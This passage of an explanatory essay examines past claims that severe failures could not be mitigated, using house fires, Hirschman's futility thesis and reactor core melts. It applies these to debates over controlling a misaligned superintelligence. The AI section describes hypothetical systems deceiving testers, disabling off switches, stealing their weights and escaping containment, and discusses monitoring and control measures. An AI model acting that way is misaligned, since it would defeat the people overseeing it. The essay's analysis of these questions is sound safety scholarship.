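# Past claims that severe failures could not be mitigated, and what they imply for controlling advanced AI

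## What does it mean to say a failure cannot be mitigated?

A *futility claim* is a claim that no feasible measure would noticeably reduce a given harm. Engineers, doctors, health officials and military planners have all at times made such claims about severe harms. Several well-documented claims turned out to be wrong, and others have held up. The subject has drawn new interest because some researchers now make a similar claim about advanced artificial intelligence, that nobody could control a highly capable AI system whose goals were bad.

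People use words like "unavoidable" and "hopeless" to make several different claims, so we first define some terms, using a house fire as an example.

*Prevention* stops a failure from happening. Replacing frayed wiring is prevention. The Southern African Development Community, in SADC's *key concepts* for disaster management, describes it as "activities and measures to avoid existing and new disaster risks". *Mitigation* reduces the harm of a failure, including one that has already begun. A smoke alarm does nothing to stop a fire from starting, but it wakes the people upstairs. The United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) has a glossary in which UNDRR's entry *Mitigation* covers "the lessening or minimizing of the adverse impacts of a hazardous event". The entry adds that people often cannot prevent such impacts fully but can still lessen them a great deal. (Climate policy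 uses the word differently. There "mitigation" means cutting greenhouse gas emissions, which is closer to what most other fields call prevention.)

*Containment* keeps a failure, a disease or an AI system inside a boundary so that its harm does not spread. In a house fire, the boundary can be a closed bedroom door. The Fire Safety Research Institute's *Close Before You Doze* reports that bedrooms in a burning test home averaged under 100°F (38°C) with the door closed and more than 1,000°F (540°C) with it open. Sprinklers also contain fires. According to the Pennsylvania Office of the State Fire Commissioner's *Fire Sprinkler Safety for Homeowners*, 96% of reported US home fires with sprinklers present between 2017 and 2021 stayed within the object or room where they started, compared with 72% of fires without them.

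*Residual harm* is the harm that remains after a measure has had its effect. The same Pennsylvania figures put the civilian death rate 89% lower in fires with sprinklers, but not at zero. The NFPA Journal (2024), published by the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA), the American body that writes fire codes, reported that most of the deaths and injuries in homes with sprinklers came from fires that never left the object or room of origin. *US Experience with Sprinklers* (Ahrens, 2022) gives part of the reason, which is that even the best protection has limits when a person is directly involved in starting the fire.

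None of this makes sprinklers futile. To call a measure futile is to claim that it makes no noticeable difference, and a measure can make an enormous difference even if some people still die. In 1969 the economist Harold Demsetz coined the name "nirvana fallacy" for comparing real arrangements with a perfect one that nobody can have. People commit it whenever they treat the remaining harm as proof that a measure is useless.

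Whether a failure can be prevented or only mitigated also depends on which failure the speaker means. A sprinkler mitigates a kitchen fire and prevents the loss of the house. Someone who says "we can't prevent this" may be right about the fire but wrong about the loss of the house.

### Five different claims

"Nothing can be done" can mean at least five things, and evidence that sinks one of them may leave the others afloat.

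The strongest claim is that a remedy is **impossible in principle** because a law of nature, logic or mathematics forbids it. One working example is enough to refute this, however clumsy or expensive. The claim also fails if its argument has a gap or rests on a premise that does not hold in the real situation. Years of failed attempts may make the claim more plausible, but they do not establish it. Such claims usually go wrong because the law forbids less than the speaker supposes. For example, a furnished house will always contain things that burn, but that does not prevent the people inside from escaping a fire.

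A more modest claim is that the remedy is **impossible with present means**. If somebody invents a remedy twenty years later, the claim no longer holds, but it was not wrong when made. To refute it, one has to show that tools and knowledge available at the time would have reduced the harm, and the best evidence is that somebody elsewhere was already using them. Many speakers go from "we have no way to do this" to "there will never be a way". In an article for The American Prospect, the economist Albert Hirschman gave a good reason to distrust that step. He pointed out that people cannot foresee all the trouble ahead, but they are just as unable to foresee the remedies they may devise once it arrives.

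The claim that a measure is **possible but not worth the cost** concedes that the measure would work. It can be mistaken for a claim of futility because "feasible" can mean "affordable". The Pennsylvania fire commissioner's office estimates that sprinklers cost $1 to $2.50 per square foot in a new home, or $2,000 to $5,000 for a house of 2,000 square feet, and says that fitting them to an existing house usually costs more. A landlord could accept all the safety statistics and still object to the cost. Evidence that the measure costs less or saves more than expected can refute this kind of claim, but no measurement will settle a disagreement over how much money a life is worth.

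A measure may also look **useless because the harm it blocks would come by another route**. This is called *displacement*. In an example from Hirschman's article, Wisconsin had pioneered a scheme to deduct child support directly from an absent parent's wages. When reformers proposed extending it by federal law, a memorandum circulated listing ways fathers might escape it. They might take off-the-books jobs, move to another state under a new identity, or press the woman to have an abortion. Hirschman thought it sensible to consider such reactions in advance, but noted that imagining them "says, of course, very little about their likely incidence". He also held that where such effects do occur, some of the benefit often survives.

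Refuting a displacement claim requires comparing the total harm across all routes before and after the defence is introduced. A fall in harm on the blocked route alone is not enough, because the sceptic predicts that too. How seriously to take the claim depends a good deal on the source of the harm. Fire spreads according to heat, fuel and air, whereas a burglar can respond to a closed door by trying the window. A source of harm that changes its behaviour in response to the defence is an *adaptive threat*, and a defence's past success rate against such a threat may be a poor guide to its future success.

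Finally, someone may support prevention but say that it is **too late once the failure has begun**. Testing this claim requires comparing failures already under way that got a response with those that did not. House fires provide many examples, since a sprinkler only opens once a fire heats it. The timing also matters, because a measure that works in the first two minutes does not refute a claim about the twentieth. The claim must also specify what it is too late to save. It may be too late to save the living room but not the family upstairs.

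### Hirschman's futility thesis

Hirschman studied futility as a style of political argument. In *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture at the University of Michigan, he sketched three arguments, including futility, that recurred in attacks on three waves of reform: civil rights at the time of the French Revolution, the wider franchise of the nineteenth century and the welfare state of the twentieth. He was still drafting the book that became *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991).

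The *futility thesis* is that attempts at social change "will simply fail to 'make a dent,'" in the book's words (quoted in the blog post *Reactionary rhetoric*). On this view, any change is superficial and leaves the deep structures of society as they were. The classic expression of the idea, according to the lecture, is a maxim by the nineteenth-century French journalist Alphonse Karr, which Hirschman called a law of no-motion: *plus ça change, plus c'est la même chose* (the more things change, the more they stay the same).

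The *perversity thesis* is that a reform will worsen the condition it was meant to cure. The milder *jeopardy thesis* is that a reform, though feasible and perhaps desirable in itself, would do too much harm, typically by endangering an older, hard-won achievement.

Opponents of a law requiring sprinklers in every new home could object in three ways. A perversity argument would be that residents will grow careless and start more fires. A futility argument would be that most people who die in fires are beyond the help of any device. A jeopardy argument would be that the extra cost puts decent housing out of reach of families who can barely afford it now. Hirschman observed that the first two are hard to argue together, since a measure can hardly backfire badly and also have no effect, and that different critics therefore tend to make them.

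His categories only partly match the five claims above, because he was writing about social reform, where the supposed obstacle is the structure of society, and not about infections or overheating machinery. His futility thesis is closest to "impossible in principle" and "another route". The objection from cost fits his jeopardy thesis. "Too late" has no obvious place in his scheme, probably because reforms are rarely emergencies.

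A more serious limit, noted by a reviewer for the conservative magazine Chronicles, is that Hirschman analysed the forms of conservative arguments and not their contents. The Mises Review, written from a free-market standpoint, added that a critic who accepts a proposal's aims has virtually no way to oppose it except to say that it will not achieve them. This objection is fair, because recognising an argument as familiar does not refute it, and some measures really are futile. Even an admiring account in The New York Review of Books described the three objections as "often wrong", which allows that they are sometimes right. Hirschman did not really dispute this. He noted in the 1988 lecture that any group out of power, reactionary or not, will use these arguments against those in charge, and he later advised reformers to take the objections seriously because opponents are good at spotting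 real dangers.

His work is therefore a reason to check futility claims, but each one still has to be checked separately.

### What a historical case has to show

Stories about confident experts whom events proved wrong are easy to tell and often hard to verify. For such a story to count as evidence against a futility claim, it should have four things:

- a named expert or body that made the claim;
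- a dated statement, traced to its original source;
- a measurement of the harm before and after somebody acted;
- evidence that the measure caused the fall.

The first two guard against legend. No one can check a claim like "doctors used to think", and retellings tend to drop the qualifications. An expert who wrote "with the methods we now have, little can be done" may be remembered as having said "never". We can also use the date to work out which tools existed, and so whether the claim was false when it was made or only became outdated later.

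The harm from a failure can be hard to measure. The National Safety Council's *Fire-related Fatalities and Injuries* reports that US fire deaths fell by 40% between 1980 and 2024, while deaths per 1,000 reported home fires rose by 25%, from 7.1 to 8.9. Deaths in homes still fell, so the improvement must have come from fewer reported fires. These figures suggest that prevention succeeded and mitigation fell short, but the death rate per reported fire may mislead. If an alarm lets a family put out a small fire without calling anyone, that harmless fire is not counted, and the fires that are counted look deadlier. The trend also depends on the starting year. Deaths rose by 37% between 2012, the year with the fewest on record, and 2024.

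Establishing cause is harder still, because the 89% lower death rate in fires with sprinklers comes from comparing different homes, and homes with sprinklers may well be newer and better equipped in other ways. NFPA's *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* reports that, compared with homes that had neither alarms nor automatic extinguishing systems, the death rate per reported fire was 63% lower with hardwired smoke alarms alone and 90% lower with hardwired alarms and sprinklers together. Some of the reduction that seems due to sprinklers could therefore be due to alarms, or to the sort of building that has both. The bedroom-door measurements are stronger evidence for a narrower claim, because the researchers could compare rooms in the same burning house.

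Few historical cases have evidence that clean. Some rest on a second-hand quotation, and in others the harm was already falling before anyone acted. Such cases still have some value if their weaknesses are stated. For example, a case with a doubtful quotation can still be evidence that a measure worked, though not that an expert had ruled it out. Even a case with sound evidence on every point refutes only one claim. Famous errors can't be used to estimate how often such claims are wrong, because they are not a fair sample of all expert judgments (*selection bias*).

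### Why bring this record to bear on AI?

A *misaligned AI* is an AI system that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. A *superintelligence* is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. *Control* of an AI means limiting, correcting or stopping it even if its goals are bad, so control is largely mitigation and containment after the attempt to give the system good goals has failed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is "either extremely costly or impossible". These are two different futility claims. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, separates them and argues that work done in advance could turn some of the impossible cases into costly ones. He also finds that existing research deals almost entirely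 with preventing loss of control and very little with how to respond once it happens.

*Signals in the Noise* (2026) describes older writing on AI safety as mostly treating control as all or nothing. The paper treats loss of control as a matter of degree, and cites a scale from the evaluation group Apollo Research whose middle band covers severe damage that is "difficult but not impossible to contain". If there is such a middle band, it makes sense to ask how much a given measure would reduce the harm. Nobody can yet answer that by experiment for a superintelligence, because none exists. Past claims that mitigation was futile can be checked against what happened next, although a reactor core or a bacterium, unlike a superintelligence, could not work out the plans of the people trying to contain it.

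## Why do some researchers call control of a misaligned AI futile?

No superintelligence exists to test, so researchers who think humans could not control one have to argue from premises. Some, like the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, appeal to mathematical proofs. The most widely read arguments draw instead on engineering, war and the ordinary difficulty of supervising someone faster or cleverer than oneself. Two works from 2025 make these arguments at length. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI safety. *Control Inversion* is a paper by Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies.

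In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, everyone on Earth will die. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, breaks their case into three claims in his review of the book: the system will end up with goals that its makers did not intend, those goals will be easier to achieve without humans around, and the system will be capable enough to get its way. Adler points out that the book does not predict when this will happen or by what steps. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the situation to a game against the chess program Stockfish, which will win even though nobody can say which moves it will play.

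Engineers normally deal with faulty machines by finding the faults and fixing them. Chapter 10 of the book, "A Cursed Problem", is about why that might not work for AI *alignment*, which usually means giving an AI system the goals its developers intend. The book's resource page for the chapter uses a less demanding definition, which is getting useful work from a superintelligence "reliably and without causing a catastrophe".

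### Space probes, reactors and computer security

The chapter compares alignment with three fields in which mistakes are hard to reverse. Jakub Kraus (2025) clearly explains the lessons drawn from each in his Lawfare review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*.

Defects in space probes often appear only after launch, when no technician can reach them. Yudkowsky develops the point in a later essay, *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) ("ASI" is artificial superintelligence). The engineers of NASA's Viking 1 lander foresaw that something might go wrong on Mars, so they built the craft to accept software updates by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to make the battery last longer accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further corrections, and NASA never regained contact. An AI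 system's off switch would be similarly useless against a fault that led the system to disable the switch.

His other example is the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe that went silent three days before it was due to orbit Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up over eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had flown earlier probes and knew the relevant physics almost exactly, but no test on Earth would have reproduced eleven months of weightlessness.

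Nuclear reactors are also hard to control because they can fail quickly and their safety margins are narrow. Each splitting atom releases neutrons that can split more atoms. If every generation of neutrons is just 1% larger than the last, the reaction grows about 21,000 times larger over a thousand generations, and a generation can take a tiny fraction of a second. Once the reaction runs away, operators may have no time to respond. Yudkowsky and Soares think that a fairly small change could likewise let an AI system break out of containment quickly. Adler notes that AI is worse in one way, because nuclear scientists know the exact multiplication rate at which a reaction runs away, but nobody knows the equivalent threshold for AI.

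Computer systems have to withstand deliberate attacks as well as accidents. A program can serve a million ordinary users and still fail against one attacker who searches for an input that nobody thought of. A superintelligence could be this kind of attacker. Unlike a leaking valve, it could probe the defences its developers built around it and adapt to them.

From all this Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the problem is "not surmountable with anything like humanity's current level of knowledge and skill".

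### Why there might be no second attempt

At the centre of the chapter is what the authors call the gap between before and after. Before the gap, an AI system is too weak to kill everyone or to resist correction. After it, the system could do both. In steps, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. At some level of capability, AI systems could kill everyone if they tried.
2. People can learn only from failures that they survive, so they have to do all their trial and error on weaker systems.
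3. Stronger systems differ from weaker ones in ways that matter for safety.
4. Safety methods therefore have to work the first time anyone relies on them under the conditions that count.
5. Engineers often fail at this even in fields they understand well, and they understand AI poorly.
6. So an attempt with present methods will almost certainly fail, and nobody will be left to try again.

A weak system that reasons correctly will conclude that it could not win a fight with humanity, while a strong one will conclude that it could. This difference seems unavoidable. Yudkowsky compares judging a strong system by testing a weak one to testing whether someone can be trusted with a billion dollars by lending them ten dollars, which even a thief would return.

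The "first try" in the argument means an attempt at the overall goal that cannot be repeated, even if many experiments come before it. In the essay's example, a shoe company can try many shoe designs but gets one attempt at staying in business. France fought many battles in 1940 and could draw on its experience of the First World War, but it could not go back to 1929 and build its border forts somewhere else.

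Yudkowsky claims that alignment is impossible with present means, and that it will be too late once the failure has begun. He does not say that it is impossible in principle. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons for pessimism, he wrote that he meant problems people were not on course to solve "in practice in time on the first critical try". He thought ordinary science could solve them with a hundred years and unlimited retries. He also guessed that with a textbook from a century in the future, researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months.

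Eliezer Yudkowsky does not demand perfect safety. He wrote that he would accept a system that carried out some hugely valuable task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He is therefore not committing the nirvana fallacy, which is rejecting an option because it is imperfect. He thinks present methods make almost no difference to the chance that anyone survives, which is a futility claim in the full sense.

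### Is there really one decisive test?

Scott Alexander, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe below 25%, doubts that the gap is sharp. Three chapters of the book tell a story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. In his *Book Review* on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander complains that the story relies on an invented technique that makes one system far smarter all at once. He finds it more natural to imagine many competing systems that improve over years, which would give companies some time to catch the early ones misbehaving. He writes that if Yudkowsky and Soares think a sudden jump is likely, that is their real disagreement with everyone else and they should spend more time defending it. Kraus similarly objects that Yudkowsky and Soares never make clear why they expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and systems too strong to stop. Without such a break,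 developers could keep using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe.

This objection seems right about the book, but even if AI capabilities grow smoothly, there may still be a first day on which AI systems could take over. Those systems would closely resemble the previous day's, though, which makes the earlier lessons more likely to hold. The objection therefore mostly weakens step 3.

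There may never be a first critical try. Joe Carlsmith's *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024) ties the idea to the first point, "if there is one", at which AIs could kill or disempower all humans. It distinguishes the case in which a single AI agent could do this from other cases. People might keep any one system from reaching that position and still find it much harder to keep all AI systems together from reaching it.

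Another common reply is that other AIs would stop the one that went wrong. Yudkowsky answers that if this scheme fails, everyone still dies. He also expects superintelligences to strike bargains with each other that leave humans out. Adler makes a similar point about a plan to detect misalignment early and shut the system down, which he says would have to work the first time. He is torn, because he feels that some such scheme should add robustness but would not want to bet on it with so much at stake.

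His hesitation is reasonable. Every plan gets only one attempt, however many safeguards it has, but some plans are more likely to fail than others. Suppose three barriers each fail one time in ten. If their failures are unrelated, all three will fail together one time in a thousand. If a clever opponent can get past all of them with the same trick, the figure could be close to one in ten. So the important question is how far the failures are related, and knowing that there is only one attempt does not answer it.

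People also sometimes succeed at the first attempt. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay observed that Germany had only one try at invading France too, and its plan worked. Carlsmith gives the moon landing as an example, and says that people generally succeed this way by practising in lower-stakes settings similar enough to the real one. He thinks a core part of the worry about AI is that no lower-stakes setting will be similar enough.

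### How much can weaker systems teach?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano has accused Yudkowsky of conflating two claims, that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and that they can learn nothing from experiments before it. The discussion under the *Irretrievability* essay quotes Christiano alongside Sam Marks, who argued that AI systems may start behaving deceptively before they are good at it, which would give researchers some chances to iterate. Yudkowsky grants in the essay that earlier AIs teach something, as earlier probes taught NASA something, but denies that they teach enough. Some commenters concluded that the two sides disagree about how much of what people learn from weak systems will carry over to strong ones. One added that the essay does not establish how much will.

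*AGI Ruin* roughly estimates how many of a superintelligence's alignment problems will first appear after AI systems have begun to deceive the people testing them. Yudkowsky supposes that one problem, an AI deliberately looking better behaved than it is to deceive its programmers, appears about as early as the average alignment problem. Around half of the problems would then first appear after that deception has begun. He says the supposition is a guess, and the estimate depends entirely on it.

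Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help, but only to the extent that they foresee the problems, reproduce them, and find solutions that still hold when the system is dangerous. He thinks this sounds hard. How hard it is depends partly on what happens to the problems they miss. Foreseeing nine out of ten could help a lot if other safeguards catch some of the rest, but would help very little if any single missed problem is fatal.

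Kraus thinks the best reason for optimism may be that people could use AI to speed up alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to discover the needed techniques by itself would already be too dangerous to trust, and that humans cannot tell which proposed solutions are right. Kraus agrees there are risks but finds it hard to rule out systems clever enough to have useful ideas and still safe enough to work with. The head of Resolution, a new safety nonprofit, takes a position in between in an interview with Tom Reed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast (2026). He thinks the AI companies' plans could work but that nobody has a strong argument that they will, and he expects a "phase shift" as models pass human intelligence.

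The forum essay *All technical alignment plans are steps in the dark* accepts much of the pessimists' case. It argues that every plan has to apply existing lessons to a situation in which nobody has yet had the crucial feedback, so researchers should make each step much smaller. If smaller steps lower the risk, trying to control AI is not futile, although it may still be far too dangerous.

### Aguirre's five requirements for control

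Yudkowsky and Soares are mainly concerned with an AI that has bad goals. Aguirre thinks that people would lose control of a superintelligence even if its goals were good. In *Control Inversion*, "meaningful human control" requires five things:

- *comprehensibility*: people can understand what the system is doing and why;
- *goal modification*: they can change what it is trying to achieve;
- *behavioural boundaries*: they can set limits on what it does;
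- *decision override*: they can reverse a particular decision;
- *emergency shutdown*: they can turn it off.

Control is not the same as alignment. On the podcast Clearer Thinking (2025), Aguirre said that parents try hard to keep their children safe, but nobody would say the children control them. Employees, by contrast, may disagree with their chief executive about everything and still do as they are told.

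He gives three arguments that control of this kind over a superintelligence is "essentially unattainable". The first is that control puts people in conflict with something faster, more strategic and more capable than they are, and he thinks they would lose no matter what constraints were in place at the start. In support, he cites results from control theory and computer science and the behaviour of current AI systems.

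Kraus's review of the book makes a point that also works as a reply here. Intelligence is not the same as power, and people can put more obstacles in the way. They can tighten security around a model's *weights* (the numbers that determine its behaviour) so that it can't steal a copy of itself. They can make biology laboratories harder to misuse, and they can have fast, cheap AI models read everything a more capable one writes. This suggests that the result depends on how good the obstacles are and how large the gap in ability is, though it doesn't show that people would win. Aguirre's claim that initial constraints make no difference is hard to defend for a system only somewhat cleverer than its overseers.

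*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) raises the possibility that a superintelligence would accept correction without a fight because it reasons that keeping human trust is worthwhile. But the paper warns that people could gradually let such a system decide for them simply because it makes better decisions than they do.

Aguirre's next argument, from speed, applies even if the AI is perfectly aligned. He imagines a chief executive who lives at one-fiftieth of the speed of her company. When she sleeps for eight hours, the company gets through almost 17 days. Jack Clark (2025), who works at the AI company Anthropic, describes in *Import AI 435* how well-meaning staff would come to work around her, because the company could not run properly if it had to keep waiting for her. In the podcast, Aguirre said more bluntly that human control of a superintelligence would be "like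 a fern controlling General Motors". Clark found the chief executive analogy "quite persuasive" and thought that arguments like Aguirre's were getting harder to rebut.

One reply comes from the same podcast, where Aguirre says that a system that has to keep coming back for feedback runs at human speed. The executive could insist that the company wait for her before certain decisions, which would slow it down but let her keep some control. She might still be able to veto a merger or close a factory long after she had stopped following the details. Similarly, people could lose the first of the five requirements but keep the last, and a working off switch would reduce the harm even if nobody understood the machine. However, a company that waited would fall behind a rival that did not.

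So the argument from speed depends heavily on his remaining argument, which is about competition. Companies are racing each other, businesses have economic reasons to delegate more to AI, and AI systems might spread on their own. Most of this is a prediction about what people will choose to do. Kraus objects to a similar prediction in the story of Sable, whose makers do no real safety testing in a world without meaningful AI regulation. He expects visible trouble on the way to superintelligence, such as job losses and scams, and thinks public alarm could push governments to act. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in their online material that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks". Kraus says, fairly, that assessing such a sweeping claim would take another book.

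Aguirre thinks people might in theory control a superintelligence in one way, by building it from formally verified systems (software with mathematically proven properties) and expanding its abilities gradually and with extreme care. He adds that this would require reversing current priorities almost completely.

### A case for stopping

These authors think that mitigation and containment would fail once someone had built a misaligned superintelligence, but that prevention could still succeed. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to halt the work. In Alexander's summary of their plan, inspectors would monitor large collections of AI chips, the treaty would ban research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train, and its members would enforce it against other countries, with military strikes if necessary. Yudkowsky and Soares expect the halt to last for decades but not forever. According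 to Adler, they want humanity to build superintelligence eventually, once it knows how to direct the system's goals.

*Control Inversion* recommends no policy, but in *Keep the Future Human* (2025) Aguirre had already urged people to "close the gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that is at once highly capable, general and autonomous. He prefers narrower tools, such as the protein-folding program AlphaFold.

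A halt can also be called futile, since someone might build the system in secret or in a country that had not signed the treaty. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky himself wrote that restraint by the leading companies and countries would only provide more time unless progress in computer hardware and software stopped worldwide. The treaty is an attempt to stop both. Alexander has little doubt that the major powers could enforce such a ban if they agreed to one, but he is less sure that they would agree.

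Showing that control is not futile would not settle whether to build a superintelligence. Adler does not share the view that one would certainly kill everyone, but he considers even a 1–2% chance outlandishly high if people can do anything about it. Someone could think that control would cut the danger by 90% and still favour halting development.

### Premises that history can test

Nobody could have recorded a failure that killed everyone. But the arguments also rest on more general beliefs about machines, opponents and institutions, and the historical record has something to say about these:

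- **Speed:** once a fast, self-amplifying failure has begun, people cannot act in time to reduce the harm.
- **Access:** when people cannot reach or repair a failed system, they cannot limit the damage it does.
- **Understanding:** people cannot do much about a danger until they understand how it works.
- **Learning:** small or early failures do not teach enough to prevent or limit large ones.
- **First attempts:** a safeguard that nobody has tested under real conditions will usually fail when it matters.
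- **Layers:** a failure that defeats one safeguard will usually defeat the others as well.
- **Opponents:** an intelligent adversary will find a way round any defence, so the total harm hardly falls.
- **Institutions:** under competitive pressure, companies and governments will not adopt measures that work, even after a shock.

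## Could anything be done after a reactor core melted?

A melting reactor core tests several of these beliefs, because people cannot approach it, do not fully understand it and may have only hours to act.

Operators can stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds by inserting control rods, which absorb neutrons. But they cannot stop the fuel from producing heat, because the fragments of split atoms are radioactive and release energy as they decay. This *decay heat* starts at 6 or 7% of the reactor's full power and falls to about half a percent after a day. In a large reactor, that is still enough to boil away about 500 tonnes of water a day.

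The fuel sits in zirconium tubes inside a steel pressure vessel. The *containment building*, a strong and nearly airtight shell, surrounds the vessel and should hold radioactive material if the inner barriers fail. Fuel that loses its cooling water overheats. The hot zirconium then reacts with steam, which releases more heat and produces hydrogen, which can explode. Eventually the fuel melts, falls to the bottom of the vessel and may burn through the steel.

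### What the experts noticed in 1966

The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, had no history of reactor accidents to learn from. According to a book review on the web forum LessWrong, its regulators imagined the worst accident that might realistically happen and asked designers to show that the public would still be safe. This meant that nobody had to prepare for an accident once everyone agreed it was not credible.

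The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) was a panel of experts that advised the AEC. Its 1965 letter to the AEC's chairman, *Reactor Pressure Vessels*, said that a pressure vessel was very unlikely to burst but still asked for ways to limit the damage if one did. The request annoyed manufacturers. *Containing the Atom* (Walker, 1992), an official history of American nuclear regulation, quotes a spokesman for one vessel maker who believed that the possibility of a massive failure "has been reduced to zero".

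In the summer of 1966 the panel reviewed two proposed reactors, Dresden III in Illinois and Indian Point II in New York. Dresden III was identical to a reactor that the AEC had already approved, and one member predicted that the review would be very easy. Then the panel asked what would happen if the core melted, and neither the companies building the reactors nor their customers had a satisfactory answer. New reactors were much larger than old ones and produced more decay heat, but designers had not enlarged the containment buildings in proportion. Molten fuel might melt through the reactor vessel and then through the building's concrete floor. Engineers called this the "China syndrome", after a joke that the fuel would melt through the Earth to China. The molten fuel might also set off an explosion that broke the building open.

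According to Walker, General Electric offered no way to deal with a melted core. Westinghouse proposed a water-cooled "core catcher" under the vessel, but did not regard it as proven. Both companies relied mainly on *emergency core cooling*, backup systems that spray or flood the core with water when the normal supply fails.

The panel approved both plants with better emergency cooling. It also drafted a letter urging the AEC to make this cooling more reliable and to find ways for a reactor to withstand a core melt if the cooling failed. The AEC's commissioners worried about how the public would react, so they asked the panel to hold the letter back. They instead set up a task force under William Ergen of Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Half of its twelve members came from industry, and Ergen warned that its report might be too optimistic.

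In the Ergen report, published in October 1967, a task force wrote that knowledge at the time was "insufficient to conclude with certainty" that existing containment buildings would hold if emergency cooling failed and much of the core melted. The task force thought molten fuel could escape within a few hours to a few days. But it judged that existing emergency cooling was good enough to prevent a meltdown, and recommended only a "small-scale, tempered effort" on designs that could survive one.

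### "Will not be permitted to occur"

The industry had already gone further in March 1967, when a task force of the Atomic Industrial Forum (1967), a trade body, wrote to the AEC asking that safety research follow the principle that "a major meltdown of the core will not be permitted to occur". The task force wrote that research beyond emergency cooling took the imagined accident "beyond a reasonable probability".

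The task force had understandable reasons. Money and engineers were limited, and a realistic meltdown was hard to reproduce in a laboratory. The task force also thought that extra equipment for very unlikely accidents could create hazards of its own. This had just happened at the small Fermi reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed pieces of zirconium to spread out molten fuel in an accident. In October 1966, two pieces broke loose and blocked the coolant, and two of the 103 fuel assemblies partly melted.

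The Ergen task force said, reasonably, that existing buildings might not contain a molten core. The industry predicted that the core would not melt, and said there was therefore little need to find out more. Neither said that containing a molten core would always be impossible, but together their claims had much the same practical effect, because they gave people a reason not to do the research that might have proved them wrong.

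The AEC had been planning to deliberately melt a small reactor core in a test in Idaho. In 1967 it changed the project's main purpose to testing emergency cooling. Its regulators kept asking for a study of designs that could withstand a melt, but Walker reports that the division in charge of research ignored them. The cooling tests also ran late, and by early 1970 the AEC did not expect the main experiments to begin until late 1974. For years, then, the industry relied on emergency cooling systems that nobody had tried under real accident conditions.

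The AEC did not give up on containment altogether. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how General Electric proposed looser containment rules in exchange for more reliable cooling. The AEC refused, and one of its advisers, Clifford Beck, defended the value of having independent safeguards of different kinds. Even so, the rules became weaker. A 1965 draft of the AEC's design criteria required the building to survive a complete failure of emergency cooling, but the 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin".

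E. P. Epler, a consultant to the ACRS, objected in 1969 that by not trying to mitigate a core melt, the industry had put "the entire burden of protecting the public" on the system that shuts the reactor down. He estimated that this system failed about once in every thousand times it was needed. Each plant had an event that required a shutdown about once a year, so a country with 1,000 reactors could expect about one failure a year. General Electric estimated the odds of such a failure at less than one in 400 trillion.

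These estimates differed so much largely because of different assumptions about whether backups fail independently. Epler allowed for a single cause, such as a fire or a manufacturing defect, disabling several backups together. Such a defect had already disabled the shutdown relays at a reactor in West Germany. Other experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put the chance of failure between one in 100 and one in 10,000, far closer to Epler's figure.

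### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at Three Mile Island Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, and the reactor began to lose cooling water. Emergency cooling started automatically, but misleading instruments led the operators to believe that the system held too much water, and they reduced the flow. About half of the core melted, and roughly 20 tonnes of molten material ran to the bottom of the pressure vessel.

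The vessel held, although nobody had designed it for this. Water in the bottom helped to cool the melt, and the operators got coolant flowing again later that day. Hydrogen burned inside the containment building, which also held. NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA)* says that the building kept in the vast majority of the radioactive material, and that the small release had negligible effects on health. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, took over regulation from the AEC in 1975.)

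The industry's forecast had been wrong, yet the accident at Three Mile Island did very little harm outside the plant. This refutes any claim that it is always too late once a core has started to melt. It doesn't refute the Ergen task force, which had said only that containment might fail. Half of the core stayed solid and the water came back in time, but a worse accident could have ended differently.

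Some people saw part of the danger in advance. According to Wellock, General Electric complained in the 1960s that regulators concentrated on dramatic pipe breaks and overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, in which a team under the engineer Norman Rasmussen tried to calculate the odds of a major accident, identified key weaknesses that later contributed to the Three Mile Island accident.

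### How engineers learned to handle molten fuel

After 1979, governments and companies funded the kind of research that the AEC had cut back. Researchers poured molten reactor materials into water, heated model vessels until they failed and watched hot melts eat into concrete. Some of the old fears turned out to be exaggerated, such as the fear that a steam explosion inside the vessel would hurl its lid through the containment building. The NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report*, published in 2012, concludes that the events once expected to cause a large early release are extremely improbable or physically impossible.

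Engineers also developed three ways to limit the harm from a melt.

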